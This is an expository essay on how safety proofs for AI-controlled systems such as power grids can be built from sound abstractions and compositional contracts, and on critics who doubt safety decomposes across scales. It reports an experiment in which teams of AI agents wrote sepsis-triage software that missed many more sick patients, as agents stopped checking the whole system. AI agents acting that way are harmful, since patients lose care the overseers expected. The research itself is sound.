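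Whether a coarse model can soundly replace a detailed one depends on which interventions are allowed, as an example from Beckers and Halpern shows. A campaign can run either or both of two advertisements to influence 99 voters, who form three groups of 33. Everyone in a group responds to the advertisements in the same way. A coarse model with three group totals is a good abstraction as long as the campaign can only run advertisements. If someone can change one particular person's vote, it is unclear what the matching coarse intervention would be. A model used in a safety proof may therefore be valid for a controller with a few fixed options but invalid for a more capable AI that finds other ways to act.

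The coarse model could be made sound again by letting the instruction "raise total cholesterol" lead to any outcome that some cholesterol-raising diet could produce. The model would then predict that the risk of heart disease may go up or down, which is true but too weak to prove whether anyone's risk would rise or fall.

### Levels that predict themselves

Some coarse descriptions need no such widening. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b, not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Software in the natural world* as their model of a self-contained level. They define three senses in which a coarse process can be closed, meaning that it does not depend on details below it.

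A coarse process Z is *informationally closed* with respect to a fine process X if the past of X carries no more information about the future of Z than the past of Z does. The machine fails this test because knowing that it is in B changes the forecast.

*Causal closure* is defined by sorting past histories into groups, called causal states, so that all histories in a group give the same forecast. To forecast Z, one can sort either its own past or the more detailed past of X, and Z is causally closed if both give the same causal states. Every difference that affects the future of Z is then visible in Z, so one can control the coarse level without looking at the fine one. If the machine always stays in the state it started in, its coarse history carries a little information about that state. Surviving for 100 steps raises the probability that it is in A from 50% to 71%. But the fine history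 shows the state immediately, so the two sets of causal states differ.

*Computational closure* holds if merging causal states of the fine level X can produce the causal states of the coarse level Z. The theory of the coarse level is then a simplified version of the theory of the fine level.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. When the coarse process Z depends only on the current state of the fine process X, both imply computational closure, but the reverse is false. If a grouping of the fine process's causal states is lumpable from every starting point, the coarse process is informationally and causally closed. If the grouping is lumpable only from certain starting points, the coarse process may be only computationally closed, and it can lose even that if the system shifts away from its usual long-run behaviour. A new controller causes this kind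 of shift, so a safety argument should rest on causal closure.

A closed description must also describe something worth knowing. A stream of pure noise is informationally closed, because nothing helps to predict it. Causal closure guarantees the results of interventions only if the fine description includes everything relevant, which for a grid would have to include the people. Otherwise, Rosas and colleagues treat the causal states as a best guess based on the available data.

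An abstraction can be sound without closure, because it can allow several possible outcomes. When a level is closed, the abstraction doesn't need to do this, so it can be sound without being less tight. Engineers design computers to have closed levels, but electricity markets and epidemics are not designed to have them.

### Predictable patterns in unpredictable systems

Even a system whose details are unpredictable may have a simple coarse version. The best-known evidence comes from cellular automata, rows of cells that all update at once by the same rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, which gives 256 possible rules. Some rules produce patterns that look random, and at least one, rule 110, can carry out any computation a computer can.

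Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for exact coarse versions of all 256 elementary cellular automata. They grouped the cells into blocks and gave each block a single new colour. For every starting pattern, running the original rule and then recolouring had to give the same result as recolouring first and then running the coarse rule. They succeeded with 240 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that with more computing power they could have found coarse versions of those too.

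Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. But if we group its cells in threes and mark a block black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink at a constant rate and new ones never form. This gives a safety proof that if no block is entirely black at the start, none will be entirely black after any multiple of 3 steps, whatever the individual cells do in between.

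The figure of 240 makes the result look stronger than it is, though. One coarse version of rule 110 groups the cells in sixes but merges only two of the 64 possible blocks, leaving 63 colours, so it simplifies very little. Another reduces rule 110 to a rule under which everything turns white after one step, because it marks only a pattern that rule 110 can never produce. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this example trivial. They found a better one in a 14-colour automaton that can imitate every other automaton. It has a four-colour version in which nothing ever changes, provided the unused entries of its rule table are filled in suitably, and this version captures three kinds of lasting structure in the original.

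More importantly for safety proofs, they were free to choose whichever colouring worked. Someone writing a safety specification has much less freedom, because the coarse variables have to express the harm. The coarse version of rule 146 is useless to someone worried about single black cells.

### What undecidability rules out

Other results show, by contrast, that for some systems no general method can derive the coarse behaviour from the fine rules. A question is *undecidable* if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops.

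Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, proved that this happens in a simple model of a magnet, an infinite grid of two-valued spins with a repeating pattern of interactions. They designed the interactions so that the lowest-energy arrangement of the spins records the steps of a computation, row by row. They added blocks of spins that are all 0 or all 1 depending on the computation. The magnetization (the proportion of spins in state 1) therefore depends on what the computation does, and no algorithm can calculate it for every such grid.

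Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved a similar result for quantum materials in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*. The spectral gap is the energy difference between a system's lowest state and the next one up, and it determines much of how a material behaves at low temperatures. As their model materials grow, they seem to have no gap until, at some size, a large one suddenly appears. No algorithm can compute that size in general, so extrapolating from small systems to large ones cannot be reliable in every case, however good the simulations are.

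These theorems concern infinite systems or infinite families of systems, but real grids and factories are finite. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that most scientists consider the behaviour of any finite system computable. In practice this may not help much, since 300 two-valued spins already have about 10⁹⁰ arrangements. But the obstacle there is the amount of computation, which a clever proof can reduce by not checking every arrangement. The theorems also leave open whether a proof exists for any particular system, and a GS AI project needs a proof for one grid, not a method that works for all conceivable grids.

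Small changes to a model may also remove its undecidability. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, took a known family of one-dimensional quantum systems in which the existence of a spectral gap is undecidable and added an arbitrarily weak term to each site. With that term, a finite computation can determine whether there is a gap. Real materials always have small imperfections, so the result suggests that undecidability may matter less in practice than in theory, although it covers only one family and one kind of disturbance.

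In *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) define the gap so that it does not depend on the edges of the material, and prove that it is still undecidable. They also give an algorithm that produces certified upper limits, which come as close to the true gap as one likes with enough computation. For the kagome antiferromagnet, a much-studied magnetic model, the algorithm gives an upper limit of 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbouring spins. No general algorithm can produce lower limits that converge on the true gap, or compute how long the upper limits will take to get close.

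A safety proof usually needs only an upper or a lower bound, and it matters which. If a device is safe when the gap is small, the algorithm will eventually provide the proof. No general method will do so for a device that is safe when the gap is large, so engineers would have to rely on special features of the material. The warning about extrapolation is the main thing that carries over to ordinary finite systems. Tests on a 39-node network do not show that a national grid behaves the same way, because that requires an argument that holds at every size up to that of the grid.

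### Learning abstractions from data

Engineers cannot write every abstraction by hand, so researchers would like AI systems to learn abstractions with a limit on their error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that an agent should build a symbolic abstraction while it learns to predict, so that a verifier can check its plans throughout. The paper cites earlier work on learned world models whose abstraction error can be measured, and on learned models that improve an agent's behaviour with a safety guarantee. It proposes combining these in future research and does not claim that anyone has done so for a system the size of a grid.

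A model can have low measured error and still be unsound. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe, because errors anywhere from the sensors to the planner can lead to unsafe decisions. The machine with two states shows how an accurate model can lead to an unsafe decision even with perfect sensors. Suppose the machine has spent 95% of its time in A. A model fitted to its records will give the working state a failure rate of 0.145% per step and predict, correctly for that pattern of use, that about 13.5% of such machines fail within 100 steps. An AI that uses this model to choose settings may then move the machine to B, where 63% fail within 100 steps. The model's average error was small only because the records contained so little data from B.

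A learner can guard against this by keeping two models, one cautious and one permissive. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) applies this method to planning problems, in which software learns from demonstrations what each action does. Plans from the cautious model are certain to work, but that model often rejects other plans that would work. The permissive model keeps every plan that the demonstrations have not ruled out. With enough demonstrations the two models converge on the truth, and until then the difference between them shows how much remains unknown. The guarantee holds when the learner can observe the whole state, which is rarely possible in a power grid or a hospital.

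When outcomes are random, a learned limit may also be wrong by chance. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in B is below 2%, an engineer needs about 150 independent steps without a failure, all in B. If B is dangerous, a careful operator will have avoided collecting those data.

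## How can proofs about parts be combined into a guarantee for the whole?

A sound abstraction makes a model smaller, but a model of a large system usually still has too many states to check as a whole. Verification researchers call this *state explosion*. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, because each value of one variable can occur with every value of the others. If a grid model has 12 variables and an engineer divides the range of each into 10 bins, the model has 10¹² cells. A computer that checks a million cells a second would need about 12 days, and with six more variables it would need over 30,000 years. *Model checking* (2019) explains that components running side by side cause the same problem, because their combined state space is the product of their separate ones.

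The obvious remedy is to check the parts separately. If the 12 variables fall into four modules of three, each module has 1,000 cells and the four together have only 4,000. Because the modules affect one another, the engineer must also state which assumptions about the other modules each proof relies on, and prove that those assumptions hold. If each module receives two signals from its neighbours, with 10 bins each, the total rises to 400,000 combinations, which is still 2.5 million times fewer than the trillion for all 12 variables together.

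### Contracts between components

A *contract* states what a component guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Proving properties with contracts is called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) credits the computer scientist Amir Pnueli with formulating this style of proof in 1985.

*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes a contract as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. It holds if every system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. With two components, the simplest proof has three steps:

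1. Prove ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩. For example, a battery station stays connected as long as the voltage is between 380 and 420 kilovolts.
2. Prove ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, where "true" means that nothing is assumed. Here, the voltage regulator keeps the voltage in that range whatever the battery station does.
3. Conclude that M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P, so the battery station stays connected.

This rule avoids having to examine the combined states of the station and the regulator, but it only works when the dependence runs in one direction. On a real grid, the regulator may need the battery station to control the voltage. The second contract then becomes "the voltage stays in range as long as the battery station is connected". The two contracts now depend on each other, and by themselves they don't guarantee that the station stays connected or that the voltage stays in range, because both would also be true of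 a grid where the station has disconnected and the voltage is far out of range.

Induction over time solves this. The engineer proves two slightly different contracts. The first is that if the voltage has been in range up to now, the station will be connected at the next step. The second is that if the station has been connected up to now, the voltage will be in range at the next step. If both conditions hold at the start, then both hold at step 1, therefore at step 2, and so on.

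The argument can break down in continuous time because there is no next step. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns that circular contracts do not directly imply the conclusion there, and points to systems whose rates of change vary too abruptly near some states. Suppose that x grows at the rate √y, that y grows at the rate √x, and that both start at zero. Each stays at zero as long as the other does. But x = y = t²/4 also satisfies both equations, so the two can leave zero together. This cannot happen if each guarantee outlasts its assumption by some fixed time, however short, because the induction then has steps again.

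Finding contracts that fit together is the harder task. Each component must assume little enough that its neighbours can guarantee those assumptions, but enough that it can guarantee something useful itself. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) calls designing contracts "a much harder problem" than using given ones, especially when the reasoning is circular. The example's count of 4,000 cells therefore excludes the work of finding the contracts, which may be most of the total.

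Contracts can also connect levels of description. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) does this with *refinement*. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. For instance, a dispatch model might rely on a power station to reach its ordered output within five minutes, provided that the grid's frequency stays between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz. Engineers with a detailed model of the station might prove that it reaches that output within four minutes at any frequency from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz. Their contract refines the coarser one, so the dispatch model can use the coarser contract without representing the station's boilers and valves.

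Capucci and Myers give one rule for connecting components at the same level and another for connecting levels. The first is to check that the components' guarantees, together with the assumptions about the outside world, imply what each component assumes. The second is to map the fine system to a coarse one in a way that preserves how the system moves, much like the sound abstractions of the previous section. Any certificate for the coarse system then carries over to the fine one.

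### Loops and the small-gain condition

The contracts described so far are either met or broken, but many engineering guarantees are a matter of degree. For example, the less the voltage varies in one region, the less it varies in neighbouring regions. *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018) handles this with parameterised contracts, in which the guaranteed bound is a function of the assumed bound.

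Let e₁ and e₂ be the largest deviations of the voltage in two neighbouring regions, as fractions of the normal voltage. Suppose engineers have proved

e₁ ≤ 0.5·e₂ + 0.01 and e₂ ≤ 0.8·e₁ + 0.01.

The 0.01 in each line comes from disturbances within the region, and 0.5 and 0.8 are the *gains*, which measure how strongly one region's deviation affects the other's. Substituting the second line into the first gives

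e₁ ≤ 0.5·(0.8·e₁ + 0.01) + 0.01 = 0.4·e₁ + 0.015.

Subtracting 0.4·e₁ from both sides leaves 0.6·e₁ ≤ 0.015, so e₁ ≤ 0.025, and the second line then gives e₂ ≤ 0.03. The subtraction is valid only if e₁ is finite, which again must be proved by induction over time. The induction is possible because a deviation of at most 3% in the second region keeps the first within 2.5%, and vice versa.

The factor 0.4, the product of the two gains, is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one trip around the loop. A *small-gain condition* requires this product to be less than 1. The table shows the effect of increasing the first gain while the second stays at 0.8.

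| First gain | Product of gains | Bound on e₁ | Bound on e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1.25 | 1.0 | none | none |

In the last row, the substitution gives e₁ ≤ e₁ + 0.0225, which is true of every number, so it sets no limit on e₁. The same is true when the coefficient of e₁ on the right is above 1. The guarantee becomes useless well before the coefficient reaches 1, since no grid can operate with voltages 55% away from normal.

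The grid may still be stable if the product is 1 or more, because the gains are worst-case bounds and the true effects may be smaller or partly cancel. But some real loops amplify disturbances. In the Iberian blackout, high voltage caused generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further. No choice of contracts can give a good bound for a loop like that, so engineers would have to change the grid, for example by connecting more equipment that lowers the voltage.

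### Composing Lyapunov functions

For systems that change continuously, the standard certificate of stability is a *Lyapunov function*. It assigns each state a number that behaves like energy, zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If the number never rises as the system moves, a system that starts below a given value stays below it. For example, friction drains the energy of a marble released in a bowl, so the marble can't climb higher than it started. *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) points out that the method's main advantage is that it doesn't require solving the equations of motion.

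Suppose a voltage deviation x shrinks at a rate equal to its size, so its rate of change is x′ = −x. Let V = x². Then V changes at the rate 2x·x′ = −2x², which is never positive, so V is a Lyapunov function.

A component of a larger system also receives inputs from its neighbours. If an input a disturbs the voltage, so that x′ = −x + a, then

V′ = −2x² + 2ax ≤ a² − V,

because 2ax is never more than a² + x². V therefore falls whenever x² is larger than a², and in the long run the deviation is no larger than the largest input. Control theorists call this property *input-to-state stability*. It already has the form of a contract, which assumes a limit on the input and guarantees a limit on the state.

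Capucci and Myers, whose work ARIA funded, use this resemblance to compose Lyapunov functions in the same way as contracts. Each component has its own Lyapunov function, along with a measure of its inputs and another of its outputs. The Lyapunov function for the whole system is the sum of the components' functions. Each connection uses up some of the components' natural decay, an amount they call the *slack*. Slacks add up as an engineer makes more connections, and the total must stay below the decay available.

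Two components like the one above, joined in a loop with gains of 0.5 and 0.8, show how this works. The first receives the input 0.5·x₂ and the second receives 0.8·x₁, which gives

V₁′ ≤ 0.25·V₂ − V₁ and V₂′ ≤ 0.64·V₁ − V₂.

Adding the two lines gives (V₁ + V₂)′ ≤ −0.36·V₁ − 0.75·V₂, so the sum always falls until both deviations reach zero. The connections offset at most 64% of the decay. If another connection offset a further 40%, the total would exceed 100% and the proof would fail.

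The plain sum of the Lyapunov functions can also fail to prove stability when the loop is stable. With gains of 0.25 and 2, the product is only 0.5, but the sum can rise because V₂′ may be as large as 4·V₁ − V₂. Weighting V₁ by 8 repairs the proof, because 8·V₁ + V₂ always falls. This weight is easy to find for two components, but a system with thousands requires a search for suitable weights as well as for the Lyapunov functions themselves.

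The method has separate versions for step-by-step machines, partly observable random processes, and differential equations. Capucci and Myers focus on the algebra and leave practical implementations for later. They have shown how certificates for a large system could fit together, but not how hard it would be to find them for a real grid.

### Combining short skills into long plans

Engineers can also divide a task by time. In *temporal abstraction*, a planner treats a long series of small actions as a single step. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and reward, call such a series an *option* or skill. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) defines an option by the states where it may start, a policy for choosing the small actions, and a rule for when to stop. A planner that moves a robot across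 a building can choose from skills such as "go to the next room" and make a dozen decisions instead of thousands.

According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of this field, skills form a chain only if each ends in a region from which the next can succeed. To prove a guarantee for a plan of two skills, the second skill's certificate has to cover every state in which the first might end. If the first skill succeeds with probability at least p₁, and the second succeeds with probability at least p₂ from every such state, the plan succeeds with probability at least p₁ × p₂. The two skills need not be independent, because p₂ holds wherever the first skill ends.

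Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) put this into practice with neural networks in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*. Their test environment is a three-by-three grid of rooms. An agent must travel from a small region in one corner room to a small region in the opposite corner room without touching certain walls. At each step it can move up to 0.1 room-widths in each direction, and random noise disturbs the movement.

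Each skill has a certificate called a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, which resembles a Lyapunov function for random systems. It is a function V of the agent's position that is never negative, is at most 1 where the skill starts, and is at least some number λ in the unsafe region. Until the agent reaches its goal, the expected value of V must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step. Since V is never negative, its expected value can't fall forever, so the agent must eventually reach either the goal or the unsafe region. Because V starts at 1 or less and tends to fall, the chance that it ever climbs to λ is at most 1/λ. With λ = 10, the agent reaches the goal safely with probability at least 90%.

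Žikelić and colleagues also proved a tighter bound. The agent moves only a little at each step, so it cannot reach the unsafe region immediately, and V tends to shrink in the meantime. In one of their calculations, the guarantee for λ = 100 improves from 99% to about 99.87%.

The earlier method of *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) failed to produce any guarantee when applied to the whole journey at once. A policy from ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes hit the walls. Dividing the journey into trips between rooms, with up to four hours allowed for each, produced certificates for nine trips, with guaranteed success rates from 57.7% to 75.1%. The best certified route used three of these trips, with rates of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to a guarantee of about 33% for the whole journey. A simpler route through another corner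 room could not be used because one of its trips had no certificate.

This is a success for composition, since the undivided task had no guarantee. But 33% is far too low for a safety case. The true success rate is probably much higher, as none of the trajectories that the paper plots for the certified route touches a wall. The guarantee falls below the true rate because of the certificates, which Žikelić and colleagues acknowledge need not be tight. Long plans would need much better certificates, since a plan of 100 skills, each guaranteed at 99%, has an overall guarantee of only 37%. The method also requires the equations of motion, including the distribution of the noise.

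*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for equations by learning from a simulator. The agent also moves from room to room, but it must avoid moving adversaries. For each room, the method trains a policy together with a small model of how that policy behaves. A planner then uses these models to choose a route. Delgrange and colleagues trained the policies on a map of nine rooms with 11 adversaries and reused them on larger maps. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning failed to reach the target even on the original task.

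In Delgrange and colleagues' system, the planner has to track which door the agent used to enter its current room. The same policy may cross a room safely from the west door but hit an obstacle from the north door, so the room number alone isn't enough for planning. With the entry door added, the planner can find the best plan without any other information about how the agent got there.

Learning from a simulator gives a weaker guarantee. Delgrange and colleagues can put a limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the gap between the success rates in the small model and in the simulator. This limit grows as episodes get longer and as the method discounts later success less. For an average episode of 100 steps and a discount of 1% per step, the small model's average error per step has to be below about one in 100,000 to keep the gap under 10 percentage points. The result also depends on the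 simulator being right.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) shows a similar trade-off between the size of the system and the strength of the guarantee. Its method trains neural controllers together with certificates for systems with continuous random noise. It met a 95% threshold for reaching the goal safely on three control problems, including a pendulum that has to swing upright and a three-variable system that is chaotic even without noise. That is far better than the earlier 57.7% to 75.1%, but each problem had only two or three variables, about as many as one module in the 12-variable example. On a test problem that can have any number of variables, some of the larger versions ran out of memory.

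Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, confirm that the usual ways of finding such certificates do not scale well to large or continuous systems. To save computation, they propose using the *value function* that reinforcement learning already estimates, which gives the reward a policy can expect from each state. They prove that, with suitable rewards, this function yields a valid certificate for a policy that meets the specification with probability 1. So far they have tested the idea only on small grid worlds with finitely many states.

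Studies of larger or more realistic tasks tend to offer statistical evidence instead of proof. *From Global to Local* (2026) combines a rough certificate for the whole state space with finer ones computed during operation, and tests this on simulated drone races. Its certificates hold for states drawn from the distribution used in verification, but an opponent may force the drone into states that are rare in that distribution. Ascari and colleagues estimate the safety of whole skills from experience. On the larger of their two maps, the learner committed 87% fewer safety violations during training with these estimates than without them, and an estimator trained in advance brought violations close to zero. The method does not give a proven limit on violations. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a planner chains a robot's learned skills and makes a new plan after each one. It uses a learned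 model's predictions to judge whether a skill has worked, so a proof about the plan would only be as reliable as those predictions.

All of these tasks are far smaller than a national grid. Composition makes the growth in difficulty manageable, but every component or skill still needs its own certificate, and in 2026 a certificate for even a few continuous variables took a lot of computation.

### Influences that bypass the interface

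All of these methods assume that the parts affect one another only through known interfaces. One of the main ideas of the approach in *Doctrines of Dynamical Systems* (Myers, 2023) is that a system interacts with its environment through an interface. In its 2024 call for theory proposals, ARIA likewise asks for parallel systems with specified interfaces on which they must agree. For two regions of a grid, the interface might be the voltage and current on the lines between them. The proof then covers all effects that pass along those lines but no other effects.

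Modellers can easily miss a cause that affects several components. Suppose two power lines each have a 1% chance of failing in a given hour. Capucci and Myers multiply the probabilities of random systems placed side by side, treating them as independent. This gives a 0.01% chance that both lines fail. If storms cause all the failures and always bring down both lines, the true chance is 1%, a hundred times higher. A modeller can account for this by adding the weather as a third component that affects both lines, but only after recognising that it matters.

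Plans made of skills have the same weakness. Suppose engineers describe a robot only by its position and certify each skill with the battery full. The first skill ends in the right place but leaves the battery half empty. The second skill is slower than its certificate assumes, so multiplying the two success rates is no longer valid. Each certificate is correct for its model, but the regions where one skill hands over to the next are defined by position, not battery charge.

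The verifier can't discover an omission like this, but an AI in operation might come across one, for example by changing what human operators do in a way that no contract mentions. Engineers can sometimes make the assumption true by building the interface themselves, as with a direct-current link, which lets two grids exchange power without sharing a frequency. But engineers can't control in this way how a heatwave affects power lines, electricity demand and hospital patients at the same time.

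## Do real-world safety properties break up cleanly across scales?

Critics of GS AI see a deeper problem than overlooked influences between components. They suspect that the safety of a real system does not divide into properties of its parts and levels in the first place. No single critic sets out the whole argument, but their objections fit together like this:

1. Any system that matters is too large to check as a whole, so engineers have to assemble a guarantee about it from proofs about its parts and levels.
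2. This requires a sound link from each level to the next, and for most real systems science has no such links.
3. It also requires that the safety of the whole follow from properties of the parts, but harm often comes from interactions among parts that all work properly.
4. Even where the links are sound and every part is safe, some safety properties do not survive the passage from one level to the next.
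5. Therefore nobody can assemble a useful guarantee against real-world harm.

Hardly anyone disputes that large systems are too big to check whole. The claims about links, interactions and lost properties are more contentious.

### Does physics join the levels?

Defenders of formal methods accept that models at different levels have to be connected. Omohundro wants formal models of the dynamics at each level and a proof that the system meets overall safety criteria. In an online debate about formal verification and AI, he argued that physics makes this realistic. He said the known laws predict every experiment at energies below about 10¹¹ electron volts, and a chemical bond involves less than ten electron volts.

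Another participant, who had worked in molecular dynamics, traced the route from fundamental physics to the freezing of water. Gravity between molecules and the weak nuclear force are too small to matter, so a physicist can drop them. Quarks and gluons bind into atomic nuclei. Supercomputers can calculate the mass of a proton from the theory of quarks and gluons, but not that of an oxygen nucleus, so this step needs an approximation. That leaves nuclei, electrons and light, whose theory is among the most precisely tested in science. Further approximations lead to chemistry and then to the mechanics of fluids and solids. Each step loses detail, but on this view physicists know what they have left out and why, and they can do a more accurate calculation if in doubt.

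A critic replied that each of these approximations works only in its own domain. Those for optical fibre differ from those for friction or semiconductors, and no general method derives the higher levels from the lower ones. For example, someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict the forms that ice takes under pressure. Engineers often do not know how two levels connect. They fit a model to measurements at the higher level, which usually gives smaller errors than building up from the lower one. Where they have no good model, they overengineer until the unknown effects no longer matter.

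The two sides disagree less than it seems. The participant who defended the route to freezing water said that he probably agreed with the critic about formal verification. He claimed that a perfect computation from the known laws would give the right freezing point. That may well be true, but a proof needs a limit on the error at each step, and his own best example shows why such a limit is hard to get. For decades, physicists calculated the band gap of a semiconductor (the energy that frees an electron to carry current) with a method called density functional theory, which they knew always gave values that were too small. For silicon, its simplest version gives about half the true value. Physicists knew the size of the error because they had measured band gaps. For a material that nobody has measured, they have a rule of thumb, but a proof would need a bound on the error. A chain of proofs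 for an electricity grid would have to start with unmeasured materials like this.

The obvious reply is to rely on measurement instead of derivation. Omohundro pointed out that people cross some five million bridges, which very rarely fail. Their designers used equations, tables of material properties and a good knowledge of where those equations apply. A proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs) could certify that an AI's bridge design obeys all the same rules.

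This is a sensible use of proof, but it certifies only that the design follows the rules. The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge met the accepted rules for steady wind pressure, and in 1940 a moderate gale twisted it apart in a way those rules did not cover. Measured links are known to hold only under the conditions where people have measured them, and an AI that searches hard for cheap designs will tend to find unusual ones, which may fall outside those conditions. The claim that science lacks the links is therefore a strong objection to a chain of proofs that begins with fundamental physics, but a much weaker objection to using measured links with generous margins for familiar kinds of system.

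### Could a program be proved harmless to everything else?

Some harms occur in systems that the modeller has never seen. A commenter in the same debate, who favours software that carries its own proofs, gave an example. A programmer can prove that a program never overflows its memory buffers or runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But to prove that the program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old MySQL database somewhere on the internet, the programmer would need a description of every system the program might reach, including weaknesses that nobody has discovered.

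Nondeterminism does not help much here. If the world model allows the database to do anything when it receives a request, the model is sound, but no program that sends requests can pass. If the model assumes that the database works as documented, useful programs can pass, but the guarantee fails in the case that worried the commenter.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather engineers list the threats that concern them and ask directly why each would or would not occur. That would save a great deal of work, but a bug nobody knows about would be missing from the list, as it would be from the world model.

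Tegmark and Omohundro answer that people should design systems they can verify, instead of looking for a method that works for arbitrary software. The database's owner would replace it with one that provably satisfies a contract to stay safe whatever requests it receives. That contract assumes nothing about the sender, so the database's safety would no longer depend on a proof about every program in the world. If every system were protected this way, this particular safety property would break up cleanly.

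Redesign would require people to rebuild a large part of the world's infrastructure. Omohundro expects a difficult transition, with older systems open to attack, and doubts that society will replace its insecure grid controllers and phone systems until a disaster forces it to. AI that can write verified software cheaply would help. But an attacker could still act through whatever remained unverified, and redesign is not an option for living cells or human beings. The reply therefore works best for software and for machines that engineers can replace.

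One might also enforce limits physically. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. It proposes safety bounds that hold whatever state the software is in. A circuit breaker that opens at a fixed current, for example, protects the line behind it well. But devices that protect individual pieces of equipment can endanger the grid, as when they disconnected one generator after another in Spain because of high voltage.

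### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued for decades, most fully in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), that safety is a property of whole systems. Engineers can measure how reliably a valve opens, but they need to know the plant around it to tell whether it is safe, because even a perfectly reliable valve may release gas at the wrong moment.

One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in December 1999. Its software was supposed to shut down the engines when sensors on the legs detected contact with the ground. The lander sent no data during the descent, but in the investigators' most probable account, the jolt of the legs unfolding high above the surface made the sensors give a brief false signal. Such signals were normal for the legs. The software stored the signal as a touchdown, and when it began to act on the sensors about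 40 metres above the ground, it cut the engines. The lander would have hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour. In Leveson's view, the legs and the software both met their requirements.

Contracts could have exposed this mistake. The software's contract would assume that a signal means contact with the ground. The legs' contract could not guarantee that, because it would have to allow for false signals during unfolding. An engineer who tried to prove that the legs' guarantee met the software's assumption would have found the mismatch. The accident shows that verifying each component against its specification is not enough to prevent a system failure, but it does not show that better specifications for the same components would also have failed.

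Leveson's method still assigns safety constraints to individual parts of a system. Analysts start with the accidents they want to prevent, then derive the constraints that each component, operator and manager must respect. A GS AI specification could be written the same way. The weakness of both is that the analysts have to think of the accident first. Omohundro mentions someone who takes control of many self-driving vehicles and blocks the roads to extort money. Every car might still keep its distance and obey the speed limit. A specification for a single car has no variable for a blocked city, so someone has to anticipate the city-level harm before anyone can derive a rule for cars.

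### What happens when well-behaved AI agents form a team?

Recent experiments with AI agents test whether good behaviour in each component adds up to good behaviour in the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No software could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would by itself bring the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many sick patients to miss to limit costs.

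In the team, a manager agent divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of the other agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 points with Opus 4.6, and about 5 points and 1 point with two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A developer could not have predicted either result by testing the model alone, or by testing a team on the other task.

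Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team kept to their own modules. They ran the complete software on real data less often, so they noticed fewer missed patients, and when they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once the analysis allowed for these three behaviours. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the recommender task. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for the system's safety, with permission to change any file.

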